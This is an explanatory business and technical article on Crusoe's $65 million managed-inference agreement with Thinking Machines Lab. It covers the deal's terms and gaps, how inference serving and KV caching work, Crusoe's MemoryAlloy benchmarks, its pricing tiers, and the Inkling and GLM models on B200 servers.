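# Crusoe's $65 million inference agreement with Thinking Machines Lab

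## What did Crusoe and Thinking Machines Lab agree?

On 23 September 2026 Crusoe, an American company that builds data centres and rents out AI computing, announced a $65 million annual agreement to run AI models for Thinking Machines Lab. Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded the lab, an AI company, in 2025. Crusoe will run the lab's own Inkling models, versions 5.2 and 5.3 of GLM from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and variants that the lab has trained further for its own purposes. The models will run on servers with Nvidia's B200 chips. Crusoe will reserve these servers for the lab and operate them itself.

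Nearly everything public about the contract comes from Crusoe's release, *Crusoe and Thinking Machines Lab Partner to Power Open-Model Inference at Scale*, and from remarks by one Crusoe executive. The Russian trade site ServerNews restated the terms a day later. A shorter Chinese report, 金融界's *Crusoe与Thinking Machines签6500万美元年度算力合同* (2026), came out the same day as the release and adds a few of the executive's comments. Neither outlet seems to have seen the contract, so the $65 million is Crusoe's own figure, though Crusoe published it alongside a statement from Thinking Machines Lab.

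### The two companies

Chase Lochmiller, a former quantitative trader, and Cully Cavness, who had worked on geothermal and other energy projects, founded Crusoe in 2018, according to Contrary Research's company profile. Its first business was Bitcoin mining. Crusoe put its mining machines next to oil fields and burned surplus natural gas to power them (Albergotti, *Crusoe launches cloud product to take on hyperscalers*, 2026). When demand for AI computing took off, the company applied its energy expertise to much larger sites, including the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which it is developing for OpenAI. By June 2026, Crusoe said it had contracts for 4.9 gigawatts of capacity, and a customer had asked it to stop work on a 1.8-gigawatt campus (Bloomberg Law, *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site*, 2026).

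The deal with Thinking Machines Lab belongs to Crusoe's cloud division, a newer and smaller part of the company. The division competes with other neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI computing, and with general providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Albergotti places Crusoe in a wider move among neoclouds towards services that earn higher margins than the data centres they run on. Crusoe has money for this move. Dina (2026) reported its new funding round in *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation*, six days before the deal was announced.

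Thinking Machines Lab is much younger. Murati founded it in February 2025, and by that July it had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. A year of the Crusoe contract costs about 3% of the $2 billion. The lab's main product is Tinker, a cloud service that developers use to make custom versions of open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026). On 15 July 2026, ten weeks before the Crusoe announcement, the lab released Inkling, the first general-purpose model it had trained from scratch. Inkling's selling point is that customers can adapt it. The company does not present it as the strongest model available, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

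### What the service consists of

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Before that, a developer trains the model by feeding it a very large body of data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inkling's main training run used 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). A token is the unit in which a language model handles text, and is often only part of a word.

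After training, the model's parameters stay fixed and it is ready to use. Software splits a user's request into tokens, and the model processes them and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. An answer of a thousand tokens takes roughly a thousand such steps, which is why long answers cost more than short ones and why providers commonly bill by the token. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference as long as anyone uses the model, and the bill grows with every user.

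Only a company that has a model's parameters, also called weights, can do this work. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so customers have to use them or a cloud company they have chosen. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, subject to the licence. Inkling carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out when it appeared. GLM 5.2 and 5.3 are also open-weight models, so Crusoe can run them on its own machines in the United States without sending requests to Z.ai's servers.

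Published weights also permit fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen data to change how it behaves. Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this when it launched Inkling. Its staff wanted a version that never used the letter "e", a rule that written instructions alone could not reliably enforce. Working through Tinker, Inkling drafted a plan, generated practice data and a test, and ran the training job, which produced new weights for a model that followed the rule. Commercial users follow the same sequence. They pick a base model, assemble examples of the behaviour they want, train the model, test it, and then run it somewhere. Companies can keep ownership of the weights they fine-tune, which DBTA's *Crusoe Accelerates Open-Model Development with Serverless Fine-Tuning and Self-Serve Inference Deployments* lists as one of the attractions of fine-tuning.

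Crusoe sells the last step, running the changed model. A company with its own model could rent bare servers and do everything else itself, which means installing the serving software, spreading requests across the chips, watching for faults, and adding capacity when traffic rises. Under managed inference, the provider operates both the chips and the serving software, and the customer sends requests to a network address, called an endpoint, and gets answers back. To a user, this looks much like calling OpenAI's service, except that the customer chooses the model and may also own it.

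### The terms Crusoe announced

Thinking Machines Lab will use the service for "production workloads," according to the release, meaning live systems on which users or products depend, as opposed to tests and experiments. Crusoe did not name the products. The traffic could come from Tinker, through which the lab sells access to models; from the Inkling Playground, its chat console; or from outside programs that send requests to the lab, which is how Willison tried Inkling on the day of its release. It could also come from the lab's own researchers.

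Crusoe named versions 5.2 and 5.3 of GLM but referred to Inkling only as a family, which has since grown. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) launched a second generation on 5 November 2026, and neither company has said whether it will run at Crusoe. The fine-tuned versions covered by the agreement are even less clearly defined. ServerNews describes them as the lab's own, which might mean only models the lab has adapted for itself, or might include the many variants that Tinker's customers create. Serving those variants too would be a larger and less predictable job.

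The arrangement is a Tailored Deployment, the most customised of Crusoe's inference options. Crusoe recommends it for proprietary models and says, "You bring the model and define the requirements, we handle the rest." Its distinguishing features are a dedicated endpoint, benchmarking and a service-level agreement (SLA). The lab does not share the machines behind the endpoint with other customers, Crusoe's engineers measure speed and capacity on the customer's model, and the SLA is a contractual promise about performance or availability.

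ServerNews reports the SLA as part of the deal, but its wording follows Crusoe's general product description almost phrase by phrase. The report therefore establishes that the lab bought a type of service that comes with an SLA, but not what Crusoe promised this customer.

Crusoe will operate and maintain the whole cluster, which consists of Nvidia HGX B200 servers and the fast InfiniBand network that links them. According to Erwan Menard, Crusoe Cloud's senior vice-president of product management, most of the chips will sit in the company's small one-megawatt Spark data centres. 金融界 reports that Menard also said the lab will use the chips mainly for inference rather than training.

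The line between inference and training may blur if the deal grows. ServerNews reports that the two companies are considering batch inference, in which a provider runs many requests together with no user waiting for the answers. Because batch work tolerates delay, the operator can use its chips more fully and charge less per token. The stated purpose is to generate synthetic data on a large scale, meaning text that a model writes for use in training other models. Batch work at Crusoe would technically be inference, but it would serve as an early stage of training. The lab already relies on synthetic data. Axios reported that the final phase of Inkling's training drew on data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nothing indicates that the $65 million includes batch inference.

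### What Ott and Menard said

In Crusoe's release, Myle Ott, Thinking Machines Lab's head of machine-learning infrastructure, said the service had let the lab move quickly from evaluation to production and had met the standards the lab sets for its own systems. Ott also said the service's scale and cost efficiency allow the lab to put money back into research.

Ott's statement is a customer testimonial in Crusoe's press release and should be treated as promotional. Ott gave no measurement of speed, reliability or cost, and did not say what the lab was comparing Crusoe with. But Ott did say that the lab evaluated the service before committing to it and had already moved into production, so some of the lab's models were probably running at Crusoe before 23 September.

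In the release, Menard said that the lab has a very strong engineering team, which expects its partners to keep up with its standards as it grows. Menard explained more of the reasons for the purchase in comments published in 金融界, saying that Crusoe saves the lab time and extends what its engineers can do, and that the lab values this highly. Crusoe's engineers will work on software optimisations to make the lab's models run more efficiently.

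Crusoe has a commercial interest in making these claims, and Menard made much the same pitch in February, telling Albergotti that Crusoe could beat the large cloud companies on performance and price because it offered more "technical intimacy". The claim about time seems plausible, because serving a large model well is specialised work and an engineer who does it is not available for research. The claims about performance and price are harder to believe without numbers, and neither company has published any for this deployment.

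When it agreed a partnership with Nvidia in March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) published an announcement on its website, with a statement from Murati. It appears to have posted nothing comparable about Crusoe, which leaves Ott's few sentences as the lab's only public comment on the deal. The most likely reason is that the Crusoe contract is much smaller, covering a small fraction of the gigawatt or more of computing in the Nvidia partnership.

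### What Crusoe did not disclose

Crusoe disclosed more here than it sometimes does. In the same month it signed up the AI search company Perplexity and gave no financial terms at all, as ServerNews' *Crusoe предоставит инфраструктуру и ПО для Perplexity* records. But a price without the conditions attached to it is of limited use, and most of the conditions are missing:

- The length of the contract, and so the total the lab will pay.
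- The minimum payment. The lab may owe $65 million whether or not it uses the machines, or the figure may be a forecast of what it will spend. Only the first would give Crusoe a firm claim to the money.
- The number of GPUs, the graphics processors that do the computing. Without it nobody outside can work out the price per chip.
- The billing unit. When it launched the service in November 2025, Crusoe (2025) offered two ways to pay, by the token or for a reserved rate of processing. A dedicated cluster could just as well carry a price per GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour.
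- The promises in the SLA: what share of the time the endpoint must be available, how fast it must answer, and what Crusoe owes the lab if it falls short.
- Any exclusivity. The lab had expanded its use of Google's cloud in April 2026, so Crusoe is not its only supplier, but the contract could still reserve particular models or a share of the lab's traffic for Crusoe.
- The start date, both of the service and of the payments.

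The billing unit determines who gains from Crusoe's engineering. Suppose Crusoe's software doubles the number of tokens each chip produces. If the lab pays by the GPU-hour, it gets twice the output for the same money. If it pays by the token, Crusoe needs half as many chips to earn the same revenue and keeps the saving, at least until the two sides renegotiate the price. Ott's remark about cost efficiency is consistent with either arrangement.

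Between 23 September and early December 2026, neither company appears to have announced an extension, a change of terms or a formal start of service. In late November, Crusoe's public model catalogue included GLM 5.2 and 5.3 but no Inkling model. That would be expected if Inkling runs only on a private endpoint, so the omission does not show whether service has started.

### One year or several?

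The phrase "annual agreement" could mean two things, and the total value of the deal depends on which is right. It may be a one-year contract worth $65 million in total, after which the lab could leave or renegotiate. Or it may be a longer contract priced at $65 million a year. A five-year contract, for example, would bring Crusoe $325 million.

The press coverage doesn't establish which reading is right. 金融界 describes a single annual contract for $65 million, which seems to fit the first reading. ServerNews uses a Russian adjective meaning "every year", which suggests the second. Both translate the same few English words, so the difference probably arose in translation. Crusoe counted the deal towards its annual recurring revenue from managed inference, but this doesn't resolve the question either, because companies include both one-year and longer contracts in that measure.

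Crusoe's incentives are weak evidence that the agreement covers one year. A company with a three-year contract usually wants to advertise the total, and the press reported Crusoe's recent contract with the trading firm Jane Street as a lump sum of $13 billion. If the lab had committed to $195 million over three years, it would be a little odd for Crusoe to publish only $65 million. Still, there could be other reasons, such as a customer that wanted the length kept private or a price that changes from year to year. The public evidence safely supports at most $65 million for one year, and even that assumes the lab has promised to spend it.

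## What does Crusoe do when it runs a model for a customer?

When a user or program sends a request to the lab's endpoint, Crusoe's software has to pick a server, process the prompt, write an answer and send it back, usually while the same chips handle many other requests. Crusoe has not described how it does this on the lab's cluster, but it has described its general system in some detail. Most of its published measurements are for Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. Llama's design is public, so anyone can estimate how much computing each step takes.

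### Reading the prompt

A request first reaches the gateway, a program that assigns it to a server. That server then begins prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt before it produces any of the answer.

The prompt is usually much longer than the user's latest message. A model doesn't retain earlier requests, so a chat program resends the entire conversation at every turn. Coding agents, in which a model edits software by calling tools, resend even more. According to the open-source serving project llm-d, an agent typically reads a context the size of a code repository, writes a short edit or tool call, and then reads the whole context again with a little more added. One public collection of 219 such sessions contains 78,099 requests, more than 350 per session on average.

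Prefill strains a chip's computing power because the model works on thousands of prompt tokens at once, so the chip does a great deal of arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory. Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 billion operations per token, two for each parameter. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to every earlier one, adds operations that grow with the square of the prompt's length. For a prompt of 110,000 tokens, attention takes about as many operations as everything else combined, bringing the total to roughly 31 quadrillion. Four of Nvidia's H100 chips, the generation before the B200, would need about eight seconds at their theoretical peak speed, and longer in practice because real software runs well below that peak.

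The user sees nothing during this delay, which engineers call the time to first token. *Crusoe MemoryAlloy technology* (Landau and Berkovitch, 2025), the fullest technical account of Crusoe's system, identifies long prompts as the main cause. A long prompt also holds up any short requests waiting behind it.

### Writing the answer

After prefill, the model writes the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. Memory speed limits decode because the chips have to read all of the model's weights again for every token. Llama's weights take up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second from its memory, so four of them need a little over 10 milliseconds for one pass through the weights. A single user therefore gets at most about 95 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.04 milliseconds, so the chips' computing units are idle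 more than 99% of the time.

Batching fills much of that idle time. The server reads the weights once and uses them to compute the next token for many requests together, so serving 20 users takes far less than 20 times as long as serving one. Serving software usually lets requests join and leave the batch between tokens, so a short answer does not have to wait for a long one to finish. Crusoe adjusts the batch size as traffic changes.

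A bigger batch still slows each user down. *Self-Serve Deployments* (Mayers, Levy and Yair, 2026) measured the trade-off on four H100s running Qwen 3.6 35B, a smaller model from Alibaba, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 256. Settings tuned for volume peaked at 3,369 output tokens per second, compared with 1,759 for settings tuned to get each user's answer back faster. When the target was above about 100 tokens per second for each user, the quick-response settings also produced more in total. To tune a model well, an operator therefore needs to know how long the customer's users are willing to wait.

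Speculative decoding is another way to use the idle computing units. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The software keeps the guesses up to the first one that fails, and the large model supplies the right token at that point. The check needs about as much memory traffic as writing one token, so each accepted guess adds almost no time. With the standard acceptance rule, each possible answer is as likely as if the large model had written it alone. If the draft model proposes four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, one pass yields (1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8), or about 3.4 tokens on average.

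The gain depends on how well the draft model predicts the large one. *430+ tokens per second* (Kejzman, Hack and colleagues, 2026) describes how Crusoe trained its own draft model for Kimi K2.6 and K2.7, two models from Moonshot AI. The team looked for subjects on which the draft model guessed badly and trained it on more examples of them. They also rewrote low-level code that suited Kimi poorly, which added about 40 tokens per second. Finally, they compressed the weights so that the chips had less to read. Together, these changes raised the speed to more than 430 output tokens per second. Such work applies to one model at a time. A draft model trained for Inkling, for instance, might guess less well for a version that the lab has fine-tuned.

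For Kimi, Crusoe also ran prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. When the same chips do both, a long prompt can interrupt answers that other users are already receiving. Separate groups prevent this, and the operator can adjust their sizes to suit the traffic, with more prefill chips for long documents and more decode chips for long answers. But the prefill chips have to send their results, which can be very large, to the decode chips.

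### The KV cache

The results in question are the KV cache. When a model writes a token, attention needs two sets of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in each of the model's layers. A server that threw them away would have to repeat the prefill for every new token, so it keeps them in GPU memory. For Llama 3.3 70B, one token takes up:

2 × 80 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 dimensions × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

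The 2 at the start stands for the key and the value. A head is one of several attention units that work in parallel within a layer. Each number takes two bytes. At about 328 KB per token, a 110,000-token prompt needs about 36 GB, though its text would fit in half a megabyte.

Memory runs out quickly at that rate. Four H100s have 320 GB, and Landau and Berkovitch estimate that roughly 140 GB of it is left for the cache. That is enough for three prompts of 110,000 tokens, or 17 of 25,000. The size of the cache therefore limits how many requests a server can batch together, and so how cheaply it can run.

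Newer models often need far less memory. In *Serving Agentic Workloads at Scale with vLLM x Mooncake*, Qiao, Le and colleagues put a 100,000-token context at about 3.8 GB for Kimi 2.5, compared with 33 GB for Llama. Part of the saving comes from storing each number in one byte instead of two, and most of the rest comes from a more compact form of attention.

A server can also keep a cache after the request that produced it has ended. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it, so two prompts that begin identically have the same entries until they diverge. For the second prompt, the server can load those entries and run prefill only on the rest. If a word near the start differs, the server can't reuse the entries from that word on. Changing the model's weights also changes the entries, so a fine-tuned variant generally can't use the cache of the model it came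 from.

Caching could save a great deal of computation for agents. Qiao and colleagues recorded 610 coding sessions in which the context typically grew from 12,000 to 80,000 tokens, while each turn added only about 2,200. In principle, a cache could have supplied 94% of the prompt tokens.

The entries are often unavailable when a server needs them. The software deletes old entries when GPU memory fills up, or the next turn of a conversation goes to a server that hasn't processed the earlier turns. In either case, the server has to run the prefill again from the beginning.

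### MemoryAlloy and the gateway

Crusoe addresses both problems with MemoryAlloy, which grew out of its 2025 acquisition of Atero. MemoryAlloy pools memory from all the servers in a cluster into one shared cache. A program on each server manages that server's share. A small directory service helps these programs find one another, and they then exchange data directly. Once one server has processed a document, any other can fetch the result. Another component tracks which entries the cluster still uses and deletes the rest.

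Landau and Berkovitch report that, on a single server, this gives a copy of Llama access to nearly 1 TB of cache, about seven times the space available on its own four chips. They describe all of it as GPU memory, but much of it must be the server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and slower to access, because eight H100s have only 640 GB in total.

Fetching a 36 GB cache only helps if it is faster than computing it again. The link between an H100 and its server's ordinary memory carries about 64 GB per second, and a single network adapter carries about 46 GB per second. To get around these limits, MemoryAlloy splits the data into pieces and sends them over all the server's links at once. Neighbouring GPUs receive the pieces and pass them to the right GPU over NVLink, Nvidia's much faster connection between chips in the same server. According to Landau and Berkovitch, a single GPU receives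 80 to 130 GB per second this way, and all eight together receive more than 250 GB per second. At 250 GB per second, the cache for a 110,000-token prompt arrives in about 0.15 seconds, while computing it again would take at least eight seconds on four chips.

The gateway uses the same information to route requests. It tracks what each copy of the model has in its cache, estimates how long prefill would take on each, and sends the request to the one with the shortest expected time to first token. If a conversation has reached 100,000 tokens and server A has all but the last 2,000 in its cache, server A will usually be fastest. But if A has a long queue, an idle server B may be faster, even though it must first fetch the cache over the network. A simpler gateway that chose servers based only on how busy they were would often send the request to one that had to process the whole conversation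 again.

When more requests arrive than the cluster can handle, the gateway can delay or refuse some of them so the others stay fast. If traffic stays high, Crusoe has to start more copies of the model, which means loading hundreds of gigabytes of weights into more chips. In November 2026, Crusoe announced that it and Nvidia had cut the start-up time for GLM 5.3 from eight minutes to 31 seconds.

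### What Crusoe measured

Crusoe advertises that it returns the first token up to 9.9 times faster than vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, with five times the throughput. On its product page, Crusoe attributes both figures to a test that Landau and Berkovitch published in November 2025, which used Llama 3.3 70B on four servers.

They began by comparing a cached prompt with one that vLLM had to process from scratch. For 110,000 tokens, the first token came 38 times faster when the cache was on the same server and 34 times faster when it was on another. For about 30,000 tokens, it came 21 times faster. The arithmetic above makes these gains believable, but they compare the best case with the worst.

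The main test was closer to real use, with simulated users asking questions about long financial documents from DocFinQA, a public research dataset. Most prompts were around 25,000 tokens long and a few around 100,000, and users kept returning to the same documents. Crusoe's engine and vLLM both ran on H100 chips behind Crusoe's gateway, so the routing was the same. Each time Landau and Berkovitch doubled the number of servers, they also doubled the number of users and documents. Besides Llama, they tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

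| | Llama 3.3 70B, vLLM | Llama 3.3 70B, Crusoe | GPT-OSS-120B, vLLM | GPT-OSS-120B, Crusoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, one server | 0.7 s | 0.17 s | 0.5 s | 0.22 s |
| Time to full answer, one server | 9.0 s | 2.45 s | 4 s | 1.99 s |
| Tokens per second, one server | 7,000 | 21,000 | 53,000 | 110,000 |
| Tokens per second, four servers | 26,900 | 132,000 | – | nearly 400,000 |
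| Tokens per second, eight servers (extrapolated) | – | 330,000 | – | 760,000 |

The Llama times are medians. On one server the median improved fourfold, much less than 38-fold, partly because vLLM has its own cache, which already held data for some requests. Landau and Berkovitch tested no more than four servers, so the last row is extrapolated from the trend. They also give two figures for GPT-OSS on one server, 110,000 tokens per second in one place and 95,000 in another.

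On one server, GPT-OSS's throughput doubled, while Llama's tripled. Landau and Berkovitch attribute the smaller gain to GPT-OSS's faster prefill. GPT-OSS uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, so reprocessing a prompt takes much less compute, and caching saves less work. The benefit for Inkling and GLM will likewise depend on how much compute their prefill takes.

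Crusoe's engine also did well in a test of simulated chats, which averaged about ten turns and 10,000 tokens. With Llama on four servers, it reached about 105,000 tokens per second and delivered the first token in under 150 milliseconds.

The throughput figures almost certainly count prompt tokens as well as answer tokens. In the document test, each copy of Llama handled about ten requests at a time. If a server ran two copies on four chips each, 21,000 tokens per second would mean more than 1,000 per second for each request, about ten times what the chips' memory allows without speculative decoding. Most of those tokens must have come from prompts, including the parts that MemoryAlloy fetched so the model didn't have to process them. The fivefold gain therefore doesn't mean that Crusoe generates answers five times as fast, and a customer with short prompts and long answers would gain much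 less.

In Landau and Berkovitch's Llama tests, vLLM's throughput rose 3.8-fold between one server and four, nearly in proportion, while Crusoe's rose 6.3-fold. These figures don't really support their claim that vLLM stalls as the cluster grows because each server can use only its own cache. Crusoe already had a threefold lead on a single server, and sharing the cache across servers widened it to fivefold. Much of the lead may therefore come simply from a bigger cache. vLLM can also gain from a second cache in a server's ordinary memory, but Landau and Berkovitch do not say whether they gave it one, or which version of vLLM they used.

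### How well the claim holds up

Crusoe ran all of these tests itself, on a 2024 model and an older chip than the lab will use. Landau and Berkovitch say they have checked MemoryAlloy's behaviour on the B200, but they publish no B200 results. The document test also suits the product, because repeated questions about the same long documents are close to the ideal case for a shared cache. In its launch announcement, Crusoe (2025) limited the fivefold claim to "workloads with frequent prefix re-use".

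How often the lab's prompts repeat is unknown. The cloud company Novita AI and the vLLM team calculate the highest share of requests a cache could serve as (N − U) / N, where N is the number of text blocks requested in a given period and U is the number of those appearing for the first time. This ceiling may be close to 100% for a coding agent. If the lab generated synthetic data from many short, varied prompts, the ceiling could be very low, and most of the work would be decode, which MemoryAlloy does little to speed up.

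The baseline has also changed, as vLLM's developers connected it to at least two shared caches in 2026. One is Mooncake Store, an open-source system that, like MemoryAlloy, pools memory across servers. Qiao and colleagues tested it with Kimi 2.5 on 12 Nvidia GB200 chips, using recorded coding sessions. The share of prompt tokens that came from the cache rose from 1.7% to 92.2%, throughput rose 3.8-fold, and the median time to first token fell by a factor of 46. That last figure isn't comparable with Crusoe's 9.9, because the chips were different and Qiao and colleagues' baseline reused almost nothing. But the test shows that a shared cache can bring large gains on a much newer model than Llama 3.3.

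Novita AI's system, PegaFlow, does a similar job. In one test, eight copies of a small model shared a single 500 GiB cache instead of using eight separate caches of the same total size, and throughput rose by 56%. In Novita's production cluster, large transfers between servers averaged 194 GB per second, in the same range as Crusoe's figures. vLLM users can now get a cluster-wide cache too, so Crusoe's claim at launch that its engine was the only one with MemoryAlloy is true only of the brand.

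Other parts of Crusoe's method are also available elsewhere. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3/5.2* is a public recipe for running those two models on B200s with open-source software. It includes cache-aware routing, speculative decoding, extra cache in ordinary memory, and the option of separate chips for prefill and decode. Thinking Machines Lab could probably have built a similar system itself, but its engineers would have had to spend time on it.

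No one outside Crusoe appears to have repeated the MemoryAlloy benchmark. The closest thing to an independent check is *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and their providers. It compares 28 public endpoints for GLM 5.3. Crusoe's took 14.2 minutes to complete a typical task and 41 seconds to begin its answer, ranking 17th on both measures. The fastest endpoint took 5.6 minutes and 14 seconds, respectively. The 41 seconds include the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, so they reflect decode speed more than prefill speed. Crusoe's accuracy was 98% of the reference endpoint's, which suggests that compressing the weights to four bits reduced quality only slightly.

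Crusoe did much better with Kimi. In June 2026, its Kimi endpoints led Artificial Analysis' rankings for both output speed and response latency, according to Kejzman and colleagues. Artificial Analysis' *Crusoe* covered 15 of the company's endpoints in late November, but none for Kimi, so a current comparison isn't possible.

Much of the difference between Crusoe's Kimi and GLM results is probably due to the in-depth work its engineers did on Kimi, which they chose because many customers used it. Thinking Machines Lab is paying for the same kind of attention to its own models, so it may get better results than Crusoe's mid-table GLM result suggests. However, Artificial Analysis tests only public endpoints, and no outsider seems to have measured a Tailored Deployment.

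Competitors are also making their software faster. In May 2026, the vLLM team reported that its free software had topped Artificial Analysis' speed rankings for models including DeepSeek V3.2. The evidence suggests that Crusoe can run a model very fast when it works hard on it, but not that it has a lasting fivefold lead over free software.

### Three ways to buy the service

Crusoe sells inference in three tiers. All of them run on the same engine with MemoryAlloy, according to *Introducing Self-Serve Deployments for production-scale inference* (Mayers, Levy and Yair, 2026). The tiers differ in who shares the chips, how much Crusoe adapts the software to one customer, and how the customer pays.

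| | Serverless Inference | Self-Serve Deployments | Tailored Deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tunes it | Crusoe, in the same way for all customers | Crusoe, after the customer picks a ready-made profile | Crusoe's engineers, for one customer's model and needs |
| Who uses the chips | Many customers, within rate limits | One customer | One customer |
| Models | Open models as published | Open models, with or without the customer's fine-tuning | Any, including proprietary models |
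| Billing | Per token | Per GPU-hour | Custom |
| SLA | No | No | Yes |

Serverless inference suits customers with light or irregular traffic because they pay nothing when they send no requests. Crusoe bears the cost of idle chips and spreads it across many customers. Because those customers share the chips, the speed each one gets depends partly on how busy the others are.

Under Self-Serve, which Crusoe launched in July 2026, the customer reserves chips and pays for them by the hour, whether or not it uses them. This is cheaper per token only if traffic is heavy and steady. The customer chooses a profile for quick responses, high volume or a balance of the two, and Crusoe selects the software and hardware to match. A new deployment can take up to 40 minutes to become available, according to Crusoe's *Deploy with self-serve deployments*.

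For a Tailored Deployment, Crusoe's engineers can train a draft model for the customer's model, as they did for Kimi, or adjust the balance between prefill and decode to suit the customer's traffic. Crusoe has not said which of these steps it has taken for Thinking Machines Lab.

The lab could have used a simpler tier for part of its traffic, because Crusoe offers GLM 5.2 through Self-Serve and GLM 5.3 through both Self-Serve and Serverless. But neither tier offers Inkling, and Self-Serve launched only on H100 and H200 chips (Crusoe, 2026). The lab needed a Tailored Deployment to run Inkling on B200s with a contractual promise about performance.

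## Which models will run on the cluster, on what chips, and where?

The largest Inkling model has 975 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as the Llama model in Crusoe's tests. GLM 5.2 and 5.3 have about 753 billion each. Models this large fit on a single B200 server only if Crusoe stores their weights in a compact number format. They still need less arithmetic per token than Llama because they use only a small part of their weights for each one.

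### The models

Inkling and GLM are mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary model such as Llama 3.3 uses all the weights in every layer for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and picks a few to process it. Inkling has 256 of these experts per layer and uses six for each token, plus two shared experts that process every token, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). About 41 billion of its parameters, or 4%, are active for any one token.

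The two GLM versions use eight of 256 experts and one shared expert, according to *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, a technical profile by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. Z.ai's repository *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* lists 744 billion parameters in total, with 40 billion active. Crusoe's catalogue lists 753 billion, probably because it includes an extra layer for predicting tokens ahead. Judging by GLM's published dimensions, such a layer would have nearly 10 billion parameters.

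| | Inkling | Inkling-Small | GLM 5.2 | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 975 billion | 276 billion | 753 billion | 753 billion |
| Active per token | 41 billion | 12 billion | about 40 billion | about 40 billion |
| Longest context | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Developer's published formats | 16-bit, 4-bit | 16-bit, 4-bit | 16-bit, 8-bit | 8-bit, 16-bit |
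| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | MIT | Custom |

Crusoe's announcement covers the Inkling family without specifying how much traffic each model will get, which greatly affects the number of chips needed. Inkling-Small needs less than a third as much arithmetic per token as the larger model, yet it is about as good at some tasks. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), it scores 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, against 77.6% for the larger model. It does much worse on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, scoring 20.6% against 43.9%. The lab could save a lot of computing by sending coding work to the small model.

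Z.ai built GLM 5.3 on the same base model as GLM 5.2 and changed only the later stages of training, so Crusoe can use the same serving set-up for both but has to load separate weights for each. GLM 5.3 reasons before every answer, and users can't turn this off. It can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response, so even short prompts may require a lot of decode time.

GLM 5.2 has the permissive MIT licence, but Z.ai moved 5.3 to its own terms, as the newsletter Interconnects noted in a survey of Chinese developers' increasingly restrictive licences. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, some companies above a threshold of 10 billion must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. The rule exempts companies that only relay requests to a model someone else hosts, so it concerns Crusoe more than the lab. noze considers the licence much like MIT in practice for anyone smaller than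 the largest cloud companies.

Both families come with layers for speculative decoding, so Crusoe may not need to train its own draft models as it did for Kimi. Inkling's eight layers let it generate up to nine tokens per pass, according to vLLM (2026). Z.ai reports that improvements to GLM 5.2's single drafting layer raised its average from 4.56 to 5.47 tokens per pass.

### What the experts save

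Inkling needs about 82 billion operations per token, two for each active parameter, compared with Llama's 140 billion. It doesn't save memory in the same way, because the server has to keep every expert in GPU memory in case the next token needs it.

Mixture-of-experts also changes how batching works. A single token uses only six of a layer's 256 routed experts, but other tokens in the batch will usually use different ones. If the router spread tokens evenly, a batch of B tokens would use this share of the experts:

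1 − (1 − 6/256)^B

That comes to 2% for one token, 53% for 32 tokens and 91% for 100. Until the batch is large enough to use nearly all the experts, each added request makes the server read more weights. Serving Inkling cheaply therefore takes bigger batches than serving a model like Llama, and enough memory to hold the cache for all those requests.

MemoryAlloy, Crusoe's shared cache, will probably save the lab's users much less waiting than it saved in Crusoe's published tests, partly because Inkling requires less arithmetic. Processing a 110,000-token prompt takes about 11 quadrillion operations with Inkling, compared with 31 quadrillion with Llama. Eight B200s could do this for Inkling in about 0.6 seconds at their peak 16-bit speed, though real software would take longer. The four H100s in the Llama example needed at least eight seconds. Reusing a cached prompt will still free the chips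 for other requests.

### Fitting the weights into a server

An HGX B200 server has eight GPUs with 180 GB of memory each, or 1,440 GB in all. Each GPU reads its memory at up to 8 TB per second, more than twice the speed of an H100, and can draw up to 1,000 watts. Nvidia rates the DGX B200, its own complete server with eight of these GPUs, at a maximum of about 14.3 kW, including processors, network adapters and fans.

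The weights need memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. The largest Inkling needs 1,950 GB at two bytes per parameter (16-bit), 975 GB at one byte and about 488 GB at half a byte. By this simple estimate, the 16-bit version is too large for a B200 server, but the other two fit.

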